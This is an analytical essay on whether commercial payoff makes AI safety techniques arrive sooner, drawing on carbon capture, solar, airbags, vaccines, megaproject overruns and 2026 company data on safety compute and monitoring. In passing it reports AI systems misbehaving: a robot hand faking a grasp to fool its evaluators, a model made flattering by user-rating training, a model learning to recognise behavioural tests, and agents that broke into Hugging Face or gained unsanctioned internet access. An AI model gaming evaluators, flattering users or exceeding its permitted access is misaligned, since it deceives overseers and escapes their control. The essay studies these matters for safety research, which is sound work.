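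The G8 countries had backed a goal of launching 20 large carbon capture projects by 2010, but only five were operating that year, and all of them predated the promise, according to Eco-Business' *Global carbon capture plans lag climate target* (2010). By the time of its *Technology Roadmap Carbon capture and storage* (2013), the IEA had lowered its goal to more than 30 projects by 2020, which required every project at an advanced stage of planning to succeed. The agency observed that a carbon price and strong business models were still missing.

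Carbon capture fell short of even the lower goal. The IEA's *CCUS in Clean Energy Transitions* (2020) lists 21 large facilities with a combined capacity of about 40 million tonnes a year, 13% of the original target. Public grants for large projects since 2010 had totaled about $2.8 billion, less than a tenth of what the agency had asked of rich countries alone.

Six years later, sources differ on the number of projects. Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, using the IEA's database, gives 75 in February 2026, while the Global CCS Institute's *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026) gives 113 at the end of July. Their capacity figures are closer, at 62.5 and 68 million tonnes, and both are less than a quarter of the target for 2020.

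Solar power developed very differently in the 2010s. In its 2010 solar roadmap, part of the same series, the IEA set targets of about 200 gigawatts of panels worldwide by 2020 and 900 by 2030.

| Target | Published | Due | Result | Stretch ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture 300 million tonnes a year | 2009 | 2020 | About 40 million in 2020 and 68 million in 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Upwards of 30 capture projects | 2013 | 2020 | 21 large facilities in 2020 | Above 1 |
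| 200 gigawatts of solar panels | 2010 | 2020 | Passed in 2015 | About 0.5 |
| 900 gigawatts of solar panels | 2010 | 2030 | Passed by 2022 | About 0.6 |

The agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* was even less accurate. For years its main scenarios showed annual solar installations staying roughly flat, while actual installations rose steeply. The IEA replies that these scenarios only work out the consequences of policies that governments have adopted or announced, and are not forecasts.

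The contrast and the pattern within carbon capture both fit the revenue claim. Of the 21 facilities in 2020, 16 supplied carbon dioxide to oil producers, who pump it underground to force out more oil. Norway's Sleipner project, which opened in 1996, had no such buyer, but a carbon tax introduced in 1991 made it worthwhile. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, the owners of Petra Nova, a capture plant at a Texas coal-fired power station, shut it down for three years.

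The two technologies differed in more than money. Factories make solar panels by the million, and the price has fallen by roughly 20% each time total production has doubled. A capture plant is a large construction project that engineers must fit to its site. The IEA also blames technical risks, the difficulty of joining up capture, transport and storage, and public opposition to burying the gas. Australian regulators made carbon storage a condition of the Gorgon gas project, so its owners had a strong reason to build it, but storage still began more than three years after gas exports did.

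Nuclear power is a useful check on whether revenue prevents delay, because reactors produce electricity for sale, just as solar panels do. Builders started work on Finland's Olkiluoto 3 reactor in 2005 and expected to finish in 2009, but it did not begin regular production until 2023. It took about 4.5 times as long as predicted, a much worse ratio than carbon capture's so far. Revenue therefore doesn't guarantee that a project finishes on time, and some of solar power's advantage must come from its small, repeatable product.

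Solar power's market was also partly artificial. Germany began guaranteeing generous prices for solar electricity in 2000, long before it could compete with coal, and Chinese manufacturers later expanded with government support. Governments therefore created lasting demand for solar power, which they mostly did not do for the other technique in this comparison.

### How governments and donors create demand

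For years, there was little market for car airbags. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s, then withdrew the option because few people bought it. In 1969 the US government had proposed requiring automatic crash protection, but car makers fought the idea and the Reagan administration dropped it in 1981. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1983, and from the 1987 model year regulators phased in a rule that car makers could meet with airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1991 Congress required front airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. The US road safety agency estimates that front airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017.

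The law may not be the only reason airbags spread. Buyers had become more interested in safety by the late 1980s, and Chrysler made driver's airbags standard before it had to. A requirement can also quickly spread a technique that still has flaws. Early airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed nearly 300 people, many of them children.

The form of American regulation affected what engineers invented for sulphur scrubbers, which wash sulphur dioxide out of power station smoke. From the late 1970s, the rules effectively forced new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers that removed a set share of the sulphur. A 1990 law instead let companies trade permits to pollute, so each extra tonne they removed was worth money. The economist David Popp compared patents from the two periods and found that inventions under the older rules made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing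 sulphur. After 1990 there were fewer patents, but scrubbers removed more sulphur.

Other causes contributed here too. Many power companies met the new limits by switching to low-sulphur coal, which had become cheaper to transport after the government deregulated the railways. A rule that rewards a result does not necessarily create demand for any particular technique. If a government required AI companies to prevent certain harms, they might meet the requirement with filters and still have no reason to pay for interpretability.

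Vaccines offer more direct evidence, because governments buy or recommend so many of them. Acemoglu and Linn summarise research by Amy Finkelstein on three American policy changes: a fund set up in 1986 to cover lawsuits over certain vaccines, a 1991 recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and a 1993 decision by Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, to pay for flu vaccination. Each change made some vaccines more profitable, and companies began more clinical trials of new vaccines against those diseases. Dubois and colleagues raise a general concern about policy studies, which is that governments may choose to support areas where progress already looks likely.

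Donors can also promise to buy a product before it exists. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. This advance market commitment took legal effect in 2009. Companies would receive up to $7 for each early dose if they agreed to supply poor countries for ten years, charging no more than $3.50 for each later dose. Children in Nicaragua received the first doses in December 2010, ten months after American regulators approved the same vaccine. Poor countries had often waited more than a decade for new vaccines.

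Michael Kremer, who helped to design the scheme, and two other economists estimated in 2020 that these vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. Those figures include benefits the vaccines would have had without the commitment. GSK and Wyeth, which Pfizer bought in 2009, already had their vaccines in late development when the donors made their pledge, so the commitment probably did more to expand factories and speed up delivery than to cause the original research. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the donors paid GSK and Pfizer too much. The World Health Organization approved a third, cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India in December 2019, about ten years after the scheme began.

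### How well does this evidence apply to AI?

A lack of revenue could matter less in software research than in these industries. Acemoglu and Linn put the cost of bringing a new drug to market at about $800 million, whereas a few people can do useful interpretability research with an openly available model. Charities, universities and governments can afford much of this work, though experiments on frontier models cost far more. Developers can also copy a successful program almost for free, while every factory that adopts carbon capture needs its own capture plant. Anthropic's filters went from a research paper to a product in less than four months.

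The cancer evidence is also only a loose guide to how delay affects AI research. Drug companies have to wait to see whether patients survive before a trial can end. Many AI experiments finish within days, so long waits for results are mainly a problem for techniques meant for models that do not exist yet.

Airbags, scrubbers and carbon capture all worked, at least roughly, before governments created demand for them. The best-known AI safety targets are for techniques that nobody has yet made reliable, which also makes the problem harder to solve. A government can't require AI companies to install a dependable detector of model problems if none exists.

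An advance purchase commitment might still pay for the research, but the buyer would need a way to tell whether a technique worked. For pneumococcal vaccines, the donors could specify which strains a vaccine had to cover and let medical regulators test it. A buyer of interpretability methods would probably have to count how many deliberately planted flaws a method found, which would be a surrogate endpoint. Regulators trust blood counts as a surrogate in leukaemia because patients whose counts recover tend to live longer. But nobody has yet shown that a method that finds planted flaws will also find naturally arising ones.

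## Within AI, do techniques with paying customers get more resources and arrive sooner?

Economists can count cancer trials in public registries, but AI companies publish much less about how they divide their staff and computing power. The best figure for safety research covers one company for one week. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, and that research driven by AI systems took about 12%.

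### How much goes to safety research?

The 6% may understate the effort. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, includes Anthropic's caution that the share does not measure total effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model.

A small share can also be a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If half of the quarter's spending went to research and development, 6% of that half would be about $300 million, or roughly 70% of the 2023 total.

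The leading developers are not short of revenue either. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). They could afford far more safety research than they fund, so if a technique is delayed because it brings in no revenue, it must be because the companies prioritize other work.

The 6% is also Anthropic's own estimate, which outsiders have yet to verify, although the company calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports.

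Auditors would need a definition of safety research, which is hard to write. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to capture exactly which work ends up improving capabilities. They want rules that still work if companies relabel what they do, and they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds AI up.

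How much would extra computing power help? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of progress in AI software, in which $L$ is the labour of researchers (human or AI) and $C$ is the computing power for their experiments:

$$\text{speed of progress} \propto L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}$$

OpenAI's Superalignment team received at most a tenth of the computing power it planned on. Under this model, a team with a tenth would work at about 35% of the planned speed, so a four-year plan would take over 11 years, a stretch ratio of 2.8. If safety research depends less on computing power, as Anthropic suggests, the exponent on $C$ should be smaller. An exponent of 0.2 would lower the ratio to about 1.6. Nobody seems to have measured the exponent for safety work.

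*Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that AI safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of those accepted at the conferences it covers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Staff numbers are rougher than these paper counts. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's size for several years, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related subjects such as policy.

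Companies devote a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability than academic researchers do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and found that safety and reliability accounted for 255 of 1,272 company papers (20%) and 438 of 3,140 academic ones (14%). But the companies' safety papers were concentrated in alignment and testing, which help to sell a chatbot, and companies published little about what happens after release.

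### What companies' incentives predicted

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for the same pattern in more detail. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by type of research, then considered how each type would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

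Better ways of learning from human feedback made up the largest share of the papers, at 39%. Delaney and colleagues thought this work had the clearest commercial benefit, though they expected companies to favour nearly ready methods over speculative ones such as debate. Robustness made up 13% and tests for dangerous behaviour 11%. Only 3% of the papers were on safety by design, which includes formal proofs about AI systems, and Delaney and colleagues saw little in it to attract companies.

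Two categories don't fit the commercial incentives well. Interpretability accounted for 24% of the papers even though its economic benefits were indirect. Anthropic wrote most of them, which Delaney and colleagues suggest may reflect the company's values and history more than its commercial interests. They considered honest AI extremely valuable to companies, but it accounted for only 4% of the papers. Companies may have kept some of that research secret because of its value, which would make paper counts an unreliable measure of commercial interest.

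Delaney and colleagues also made tentative predictions that we can now check. They found no papers on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, but expected companies to take up the subject if outsiders showed it was promising. By 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were monitoring their agents in production. Delaney and colleagues expected safety by design to need outside money, and most of its best-known funding came from the British government through ARIA.

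They were less sure about "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them. This work brings in no money and can embarrass the company that does it, so they expected most companies, except possibly Anthropic, to avoid it. Anthropic did continue, and used these models to test its interpretability tools. Revenue would have been a poor predictor of Anthropic's research, although it explains much of what companies studied.

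### How human feedback became a product

The clearest commercial success among safety techniques began with a robot doing a backflip. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach an AI system a goal that nobody could easily write as a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A reward model learned to give each clip a score $r$ that predicted these choices:

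$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, this rises to 88%. The robot then practised whatever earned a high score. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

The same project also exposed the method's main weakness. In another task, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

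OpenAI brought the method to paying customers in January 2022, about four and a half years after the first paper, when it made language models trained this way the default for developers. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, this extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 originally. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and OpenAI soon had far more people working on aligning current models than on research on future ones.

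A market for a technique can also change what developers use it for. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Demand from customers helped human feedback arrive quickly as a way to produce answers people like, but it has done much less for the original aim of producing what people would want if they could see everything the system was doing.

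### Proofs and interpretability for sale

AI-written proofs have also attracted customers and investors. In 2020 OpenAI researchers built GPT-f, a language model that proposed proof steps for a checker to accept or reject, and mathematicians added some of its proofs to a public library. Several companies now build on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One of them, Harmonic, had raised $295 million by November 2025, nearly four times the budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

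Harmonic's system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal standard, with proofs written in Lean. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had thought this very unlikely, so the technique arrived earlier than outsiders, at least, had expected. But most of the money was for mathematics. Safety researchers benefit because the same tools can check software.

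Amazon's Cedar language lets companies write rules about who may open which files. A mistake in Cedar could expose customers' data, so Amazon has a commercial reason to pay for proofs about how it behaves. Its engineers describe Cedar in Lean and prove, for instance, that a rule forbidding access always overrides one that allows it. They then run the real program and the Lean description on huge numbers of random inputs to check that the two agree.

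Interpretability also has paying customers, but what they have bought is less clear. Goodfire, the start-up that has discussed a sale or partnership with OpenAI, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The Japanese internet company Rakuten has used Goodfire's methods to detect personal information in messages to an AI assistant. Goodfire has also studied models of DNA and disease, and scientists hope to learn about biology from what such models have learned.

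These uses are valuable but much narrower than Amodei's goal of finding most of a model's problems. A detector for names and addresses can be useful even if nobody understands the rest of the network. Selling interpretability may therefore speed up the parts customers want first without necessarily bringing the full diagnostic tool any closer.

### A technique that could cost its owner customers

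Text watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's writing, shows what can happen when a working technique threatens revenue. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed a method while at OpenAI. A language model gives each possible next word $i$ a probability $p_i$. The method uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each candidate a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. It then chooses the word with the highest value of

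$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

Suppose "large" has a probability of 0.75 and "big" has 0.25. If their numbers are 0.6 and 0.8, the values are about 0.51 and 0.41, so the model writes "large". If the numbers are 0.4 and 0.9, the values are about 0.30 and 0.66, so it writes "big". Over many contexts, each word still appears in proportion to its probability, so readers notice nothing.

Someone with the key can recompute each word's number, $r$, and see that the chosen words have unusually high ones. The detector adds up $-\ln(1-r)$ over the text. This averages 1 per word in ordinary writing and more in watermarked writing, and a few hundred words are usually enough to tell them apart.

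Aaronson described a working watermarking prototype in November 2022. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's watermarking tool was 99.9% effective on long enough passages and had been ready for about a year, but had not been released. In a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. OpenAI gave other reasons for not releasing the tool, including that people could remove the watermark by translating the text or rewording it with another model, and that detection might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

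All of these reasons may have mattered. But Google added a text watermark, SynthID, to Gemini, and reported in October 2024 that ratings of nearly 20 million answers showed no loss of quality. Text watermarking therefore worked well enough for at least one large company to use, and OpenAI's decision not to release its tool was about its product.

Regulation has begun to change that choice. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated text so that machines can detect it, as far as is technically feasible. The requirement was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on sale a few more months. Developers don't have to use a watermark like Aaronson's, since the law's preamble also lists methods such as metadata and logging. California's AI Transparency Act, due to take effect in August 2026, covers pictures,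 video and sound but not text.

The table compares these techniques with two from earlier sections. "Highest" means customers buy the technique itself, and "middle" means a developer needs it to sell something else.

| Technique | Payoff | First proposal | Dated claim | Delivery | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback for language models | Middle | 2017 | None well known | In a product in 2022 | Users of chat products |
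| Filters against jailbreaks | Middle | January 2025, in Anthropic's version | None well known | In a product in May 2025 | Users of restricted models |
| AI-written proofs | Highest | 2020, with language models | Outsiders gave 2–9% odds of olympiad gold by July 2025 | Gold standard reached in July 2025 | Investors, software companies |
| Interpretability as a service | Highest | 2020, for the circuits approach | 2027 and 2030–2035, for Amodei's broader aims | Narrow uses in production | Investors, a few companies |
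| Text watermarking | None, or negative | 2022, in Aaronson's version | August 2026, set by law | Prototype in 2022, in Gemini by 2024 | None before regulation |
| Debate | None | 2018 | None well known | Small cases only | None |

Techniques that developers needed for a product mostly reached production quickly, whereas debate has not reached it after eight years. Watermarking is an exception, because Google delivered it within about two years without an obvious buyer. Proponents gave dates for hardly any of these techniques, so the comparison is better evidence of how quickly techniques arrive than of whether they arrive later than predicted.

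### Safety that comes free with capability

Some safety properties may improve without anyone paying for them separately. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* by checking whether models that score well on ordinary benchmarks also score well on safety benchmarks.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put each test on a common scale and found the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a general capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

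$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
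| Reading questions used in oversight research (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Resisting small changes to pictures | −41.8% |
| Not flattering the user | −66.8% |
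| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The picture test used a separate set of image classifiers, with ordinary accuracy as the measure of capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its better scores on such a benchmark as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

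A defender of scalable oversight could reply that the correlation shows only that QuALITY is a test of reading. Debate researchers keep the models fixed and use it to measure whether a debate helps the judge answer more questions correctly, so a more capable model would not count as an improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that such controls can work, but argue that people drop them once a benchmark becomes popular.

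The reply's point about careful experiments and the warning about headlines are both right. Readers could also read too much into the word "safetywashing", since a property can matter a great deal for safety even if it improves with capability. Its correlation with capability suggests only that researchers may not need to work on it separately.

In 2025 some of the same researchers released MASK, a benchmark designed to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. More capable models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. A company therefore could not expect to get honesty simply by making its models more capable.

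This is a second way commercial payoff can affect safety. When a property closely follows capability, companies improve it whenever they improve their products, so we should expect it to arrive about as quickly as capabilities do. Somebody has to pay for work on other properties. In 2024, neither resistance to jailbreaks nor resistance to altered pictures closely followed capability. Developers then needed better protection against jailbreaks to release their strongest models, and they got it within about a year. Nobody needed a robust classifier of tiny pictures, and the best result on that task seems barely to have improved.

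Both problems come from the same field, and greater capability wasn't solving either, but they differ in who needed a solution. This makes them the most useful comparison for the revenue claim, although the filters' task was also easier than the classifiers'.

### When demand rose in 2026

Events in 2026 provide another test, because demand for oversight rose suddenly for reasons largely unrelated to oversight research. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

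OpenAI described the changes that followed in November. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers must approve a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A model that cannot pass these reviews earns no money, so methods that supply the evidence have moved from the lowest grade of payoff towards the middle one.

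OpenAI adopted these measures within months, but the idea behind them already existed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found that the number of studies rose sharply from 2024 onwards. Monitoring also existed before the breach, and OpenAI mainly extended it to training runs it had not covered. The new demand quickly brought existing techniques into use, but so far there is less sign that it has produced new ones.

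Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, according to company figures reported by IT之家, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 before the agents could act. Another system flags about 100,000 records of past activity each week for closer review, and about 50 of them reach a person. Such systems suit a company that wants to keep its agents running, but it doesn't follow that they catch the most dangerous behaviour.

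It is harder to tell whether safety research itself accelerated, because Anthropic measured its 6% share in July and there is no comparable figure for later in the year. AI systems may well have helped, since Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That index covers the company's AI research in general and does not measure how much of the help went to safety.

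Capabilities research accelerated. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the estimate is about right, safety research would have had to double its speed to avoid falling further behind.

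Some proposals would strengthen the demand. Pachocki suggested in November that each company commit not to cross certain capability limits until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out drawbacks in Pachocki's main measure of capability. It records how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so it misses what the model learns afterwards.

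In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that companies may spend on capabilities research. Companies could use the rest to serve customers or study safety. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. A company would give up less by doing safety research under a cap, because the computing power it uses could no longer go to making models more capable. But the cap would not make companies choose safety over serving more customers.

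### Do customers simply follow what works?

Most of this could be true even if revenue doesn't make techniques arrive sooner. Some techniques may always have been easier, and attracted customers because they worked. Human feedback fits this explanation, since safety researchers had shown that it worked years before anyone sold a chatbot. If the method had failed in 2017, there would have been no product to attract the money.

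The order of events in other cases is harder to explain this way. Investors valued Goodfire at over a billion dollars two months after Google DeepMind's team had given up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. They were paying for what interpretability might become, so expected revenue can bring in resources before a technique is reliable. OpenAI's watermark worked well enough to use, but that success did not create demand, and the company withheld it partly because customers might leave.

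The breach at Hugging Face is even better evidence, because it made monitoring more valuable without making it work better. OpenAI responded within weeks. The studies of drug companies used an ageing population in a similar way, to separate demand from scientific opportunity, but this case involves only one company and one episode. OpenAI may also have acted out of concern about harm or fear of regulators, rather than because its revenue was at risk.

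The sceptic's explanation best fits the first step, getting a technique to work on a small case. Success there seems to depend mostly on the problem and on researchers who often have motives other than money. The revenue claim best fits the next step, since demand matters more for whether a company scales the technique up and puts it into a product. There is almost no evidence either way about the last step, making the technique reliable enough to depend on. Human feedback has had more customers than any other safety technique, and a model trained with it can still learn to please the people who judge it.

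## What else could explain the delays?

No company can yet sell an AI agent that always ignores hidden instructions, even though customers badly want one, so a lack of commercial payoff can't explain the delay. At least five other things could make a safety technique late, and each has different implications for who gets the dates wrong and whether more money would help.

### People underestimate their own work

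Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 Canadian psychology students finishing their theses when they would hand them in. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55.5, a stretch ratio of about 1.6. Only 30% finished by the date they predicted. Fewer than half finished even by the date they predicted if everything went as badly as it could. Four students still hadn't finished two terms later, and the average excludes them, so it understates the delay. The theses had no commercial payoff, but that isn't a plausible explanation for why they were late.

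In later experiments, students described their thoughts while predicting how long their work would take. They mostly imagined doing the work step by step and rarely thought about earlier projects that had run late. Students who expected to finish a computer assignment in 5.5 days took 6.8 on average, while other students predicted they would take 8.5. The other students' predictions were about as inaccurate, but they overestimated the time instead of underestimating it.

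Working in a team doesn't seem to make people less optimistic. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes two studies of business students in which groups were even more optimistic than individuals.

The pattern also appears in projects with far more at stake. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) finds that nine in ten projects costing a billion dollars or more go over budget, in both private business and government, and that this hasn't improved in 70 years. In *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (Project Management Institute, 2026), which covers projects of all sizes, only 8% finished both on budget and on time.

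Power stations are a useful comparison because they all sell electricity. According to *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian dam, solar farms opened on schedule on average, while wind farms took 22% longer than planned, fossil-fuel stations 36%, dams 44% and nuclear stations 65%. About 80% of the dams were late, whereas chance alone should make roughly as many projects early as late.

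Private owners don't clearly do better than public ones, at least on cost. *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (2013) reports average overruns of 34% for privately owned bridges and tunnels and 23% for those under ordinary public ownership, a difference that could be due to chance. Projects owned by state-owned companies averaged 110%, though each group had few projects.

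Much of this evidence comes from one database, which is not freely accessible. In *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, Välilä (2024) doubts that the database can show whether the projects were worth building, but accepts that it is useful for studying forecast errors, which are what matter here.

If the planning fallacy is the main cause, proponents will be late whether or not their technique earns money. The revenue claim would then need stronger evidence than a stretch ratio of 1.4, which would be unremarkable for a dam. If Anthropic's 2027 goal slipped by as much as the average nuclear station, the company would reach it in autumn 2029 rather than at the end of 2027. That date may still be too optimistic, because these averages cover only finished projects, and builders already knew that a nuclear station could work.

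The planning fallacy does not explain why Hypermind's forecasters expected too much progress on robust image classification. They were predicting other people's work, and outsiders in the student experiment overestimated how long the work would take.

### Early dates attract support

A proponent may also give an early date because it is useful. Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation. In his *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021), a consultant recalls asking an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

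In 2003, Flyvbjerg argued with Daniel Kahneman, one of the two psychologists who named the planning fallacy, about what causes most overruns. Kahneman thought it was honest optimism, and Flyvbjerg thought it was deliberate distortion. They eventually agreed that both matter. Honest optimism dominates when little is at stake, and distortion becomes more important as money and political pressure increase.

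Funders can produce the same result without anyone lying. Suppose three teams honestly estimate that a job will take three, five and seven years, and it takes five. The estimates are right on average, but a funder who picks the fastest plan will see a stretch ratio of 1.7. Flyvbjerg calls this "survival of the unfittest", because the plans that look best on paper tend to be the most unrealistic.

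OpenAI and Amodei both stood to gain from giving dates that felt close. OpenAI needed researchers to join its new team, and Amodei was urging companies and governments to put more into interpretability. There is no evidence that either gave dates they didn't believe, and both expressed doubts. A company that wants to avoid regulation also has a reason to describe safety as near, though someone who wants governments to slow AI down has a reason to describe it as distant.

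If advocacy shapes the forecasts, dates should vary with what the speaker wants, and people's private estimates should differ from their public ones. The advocacy may itself be partly a result of missing revenue. Researchers whose work earns nothing have to persuade donors, governments or their own managers to pay for it, and an early date may help. In that case, the lack of revenue would make the forecast worse without slowing the work. But companies that expect a large market exaggerate too, as the promises about self-driving cars showed.

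### Some problems may resist any budget

A technique may also be late because the problem is harder than its proponents thought, in which case extra money will bring little progress. Robust image classification seems to be such a problem, since scaling up the 2024 methods to match people on tiny pictures would take an impractical amount of computing power. Making models resist hidden instructions may be another. Developers have strong commercial reasons to solve it, yet OpenAI still doubts that anyone will solve it completely.

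*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* is pessimistic about finding reliable safeguards against superintelligence with any method, because it is so hard to work out how a system far smarter than us might evade them. The paper still recommends building the best set of monitors and tests available, while accepting that high reliability may be out of reach.

A problem can look harder than it is because few people have worked on it. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, two people made limited progress on a problem that copies of Claude then nearly solved for about $18,000. More labour was enough in that case, though the task was small and easy to score. Most unprofitable safety techniques have never had a large budget, so it is difficult to tell whether they have stalled for lack of money or because the problems are hard.

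### Models change while researchers study them

Safety techniques could also be delayed because people want them to work on the newest models, which may be much larger than the ones researchers started with.

Suppose today's models can do 1,000 kinds of task and a monitoring method is reliable on 500 of them. Each year, researchers increase the number of kinds it is reliable on by half, but the number that models can do doubles.

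| Years from now | Tasks the method covers | Tasks the models can do | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 750 | 2,000 | 38% |
| 2 | 1,125 | 4,000 | 28% |
| 3 | 1,688 | 8,000 | 21% |

After $t$ years the share is

$$50\% \times \left(\frac{1.5}{2}\right)^t$$

The method more than triples its range in three years but still falls further behind the newest models. If its inventors had promised to cover 80% of tasks within two years, they would have succeeded for the models that existed at the time, but at these rates they would never reach 80% for the newest ones.

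Something like this has happened in formal verification. The tools have become much better at checking small networks, but frontier models are now even further beyond what they can check. Behavioural tests can stop working altogether, as Anthropic's did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognise them. Lindsey worries that monitoring a model's written reasoning will also stop working.

Safety arguments can also become outdated. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* describes how METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mainly by what it could not do. The model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes. Tasks of that length are far too short for the model to have been able to carry out AI research on its own or to copy itself and escape control. That argument was reasonable for this model, but it gets harder to make as models become more capable.

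If the delays happen because models keep changing, a method that arrives late should work well on old models and badly on new ones. But this can't explain all of the delays, because progress on the CIFAR-10 images has been slow even though the images have not changed.

This explanation is not fully separate from revenue either. In the example, more money for safety might raise the 1.5, but companies also earn money by raising the 2. A technique could therefore fall behind because improving capabilities is so profitable, even if nobody cut the technique's budget.

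### Waiting for stronger models

Some techniques may also be delayed because they need more capable models. Debate needs AI systems that argue well, and tools that describe a model's activations in sentences need a model that can write the descriptions. Researchers may make little progress on such methods for years, then get several working soon after a good enough model appears.

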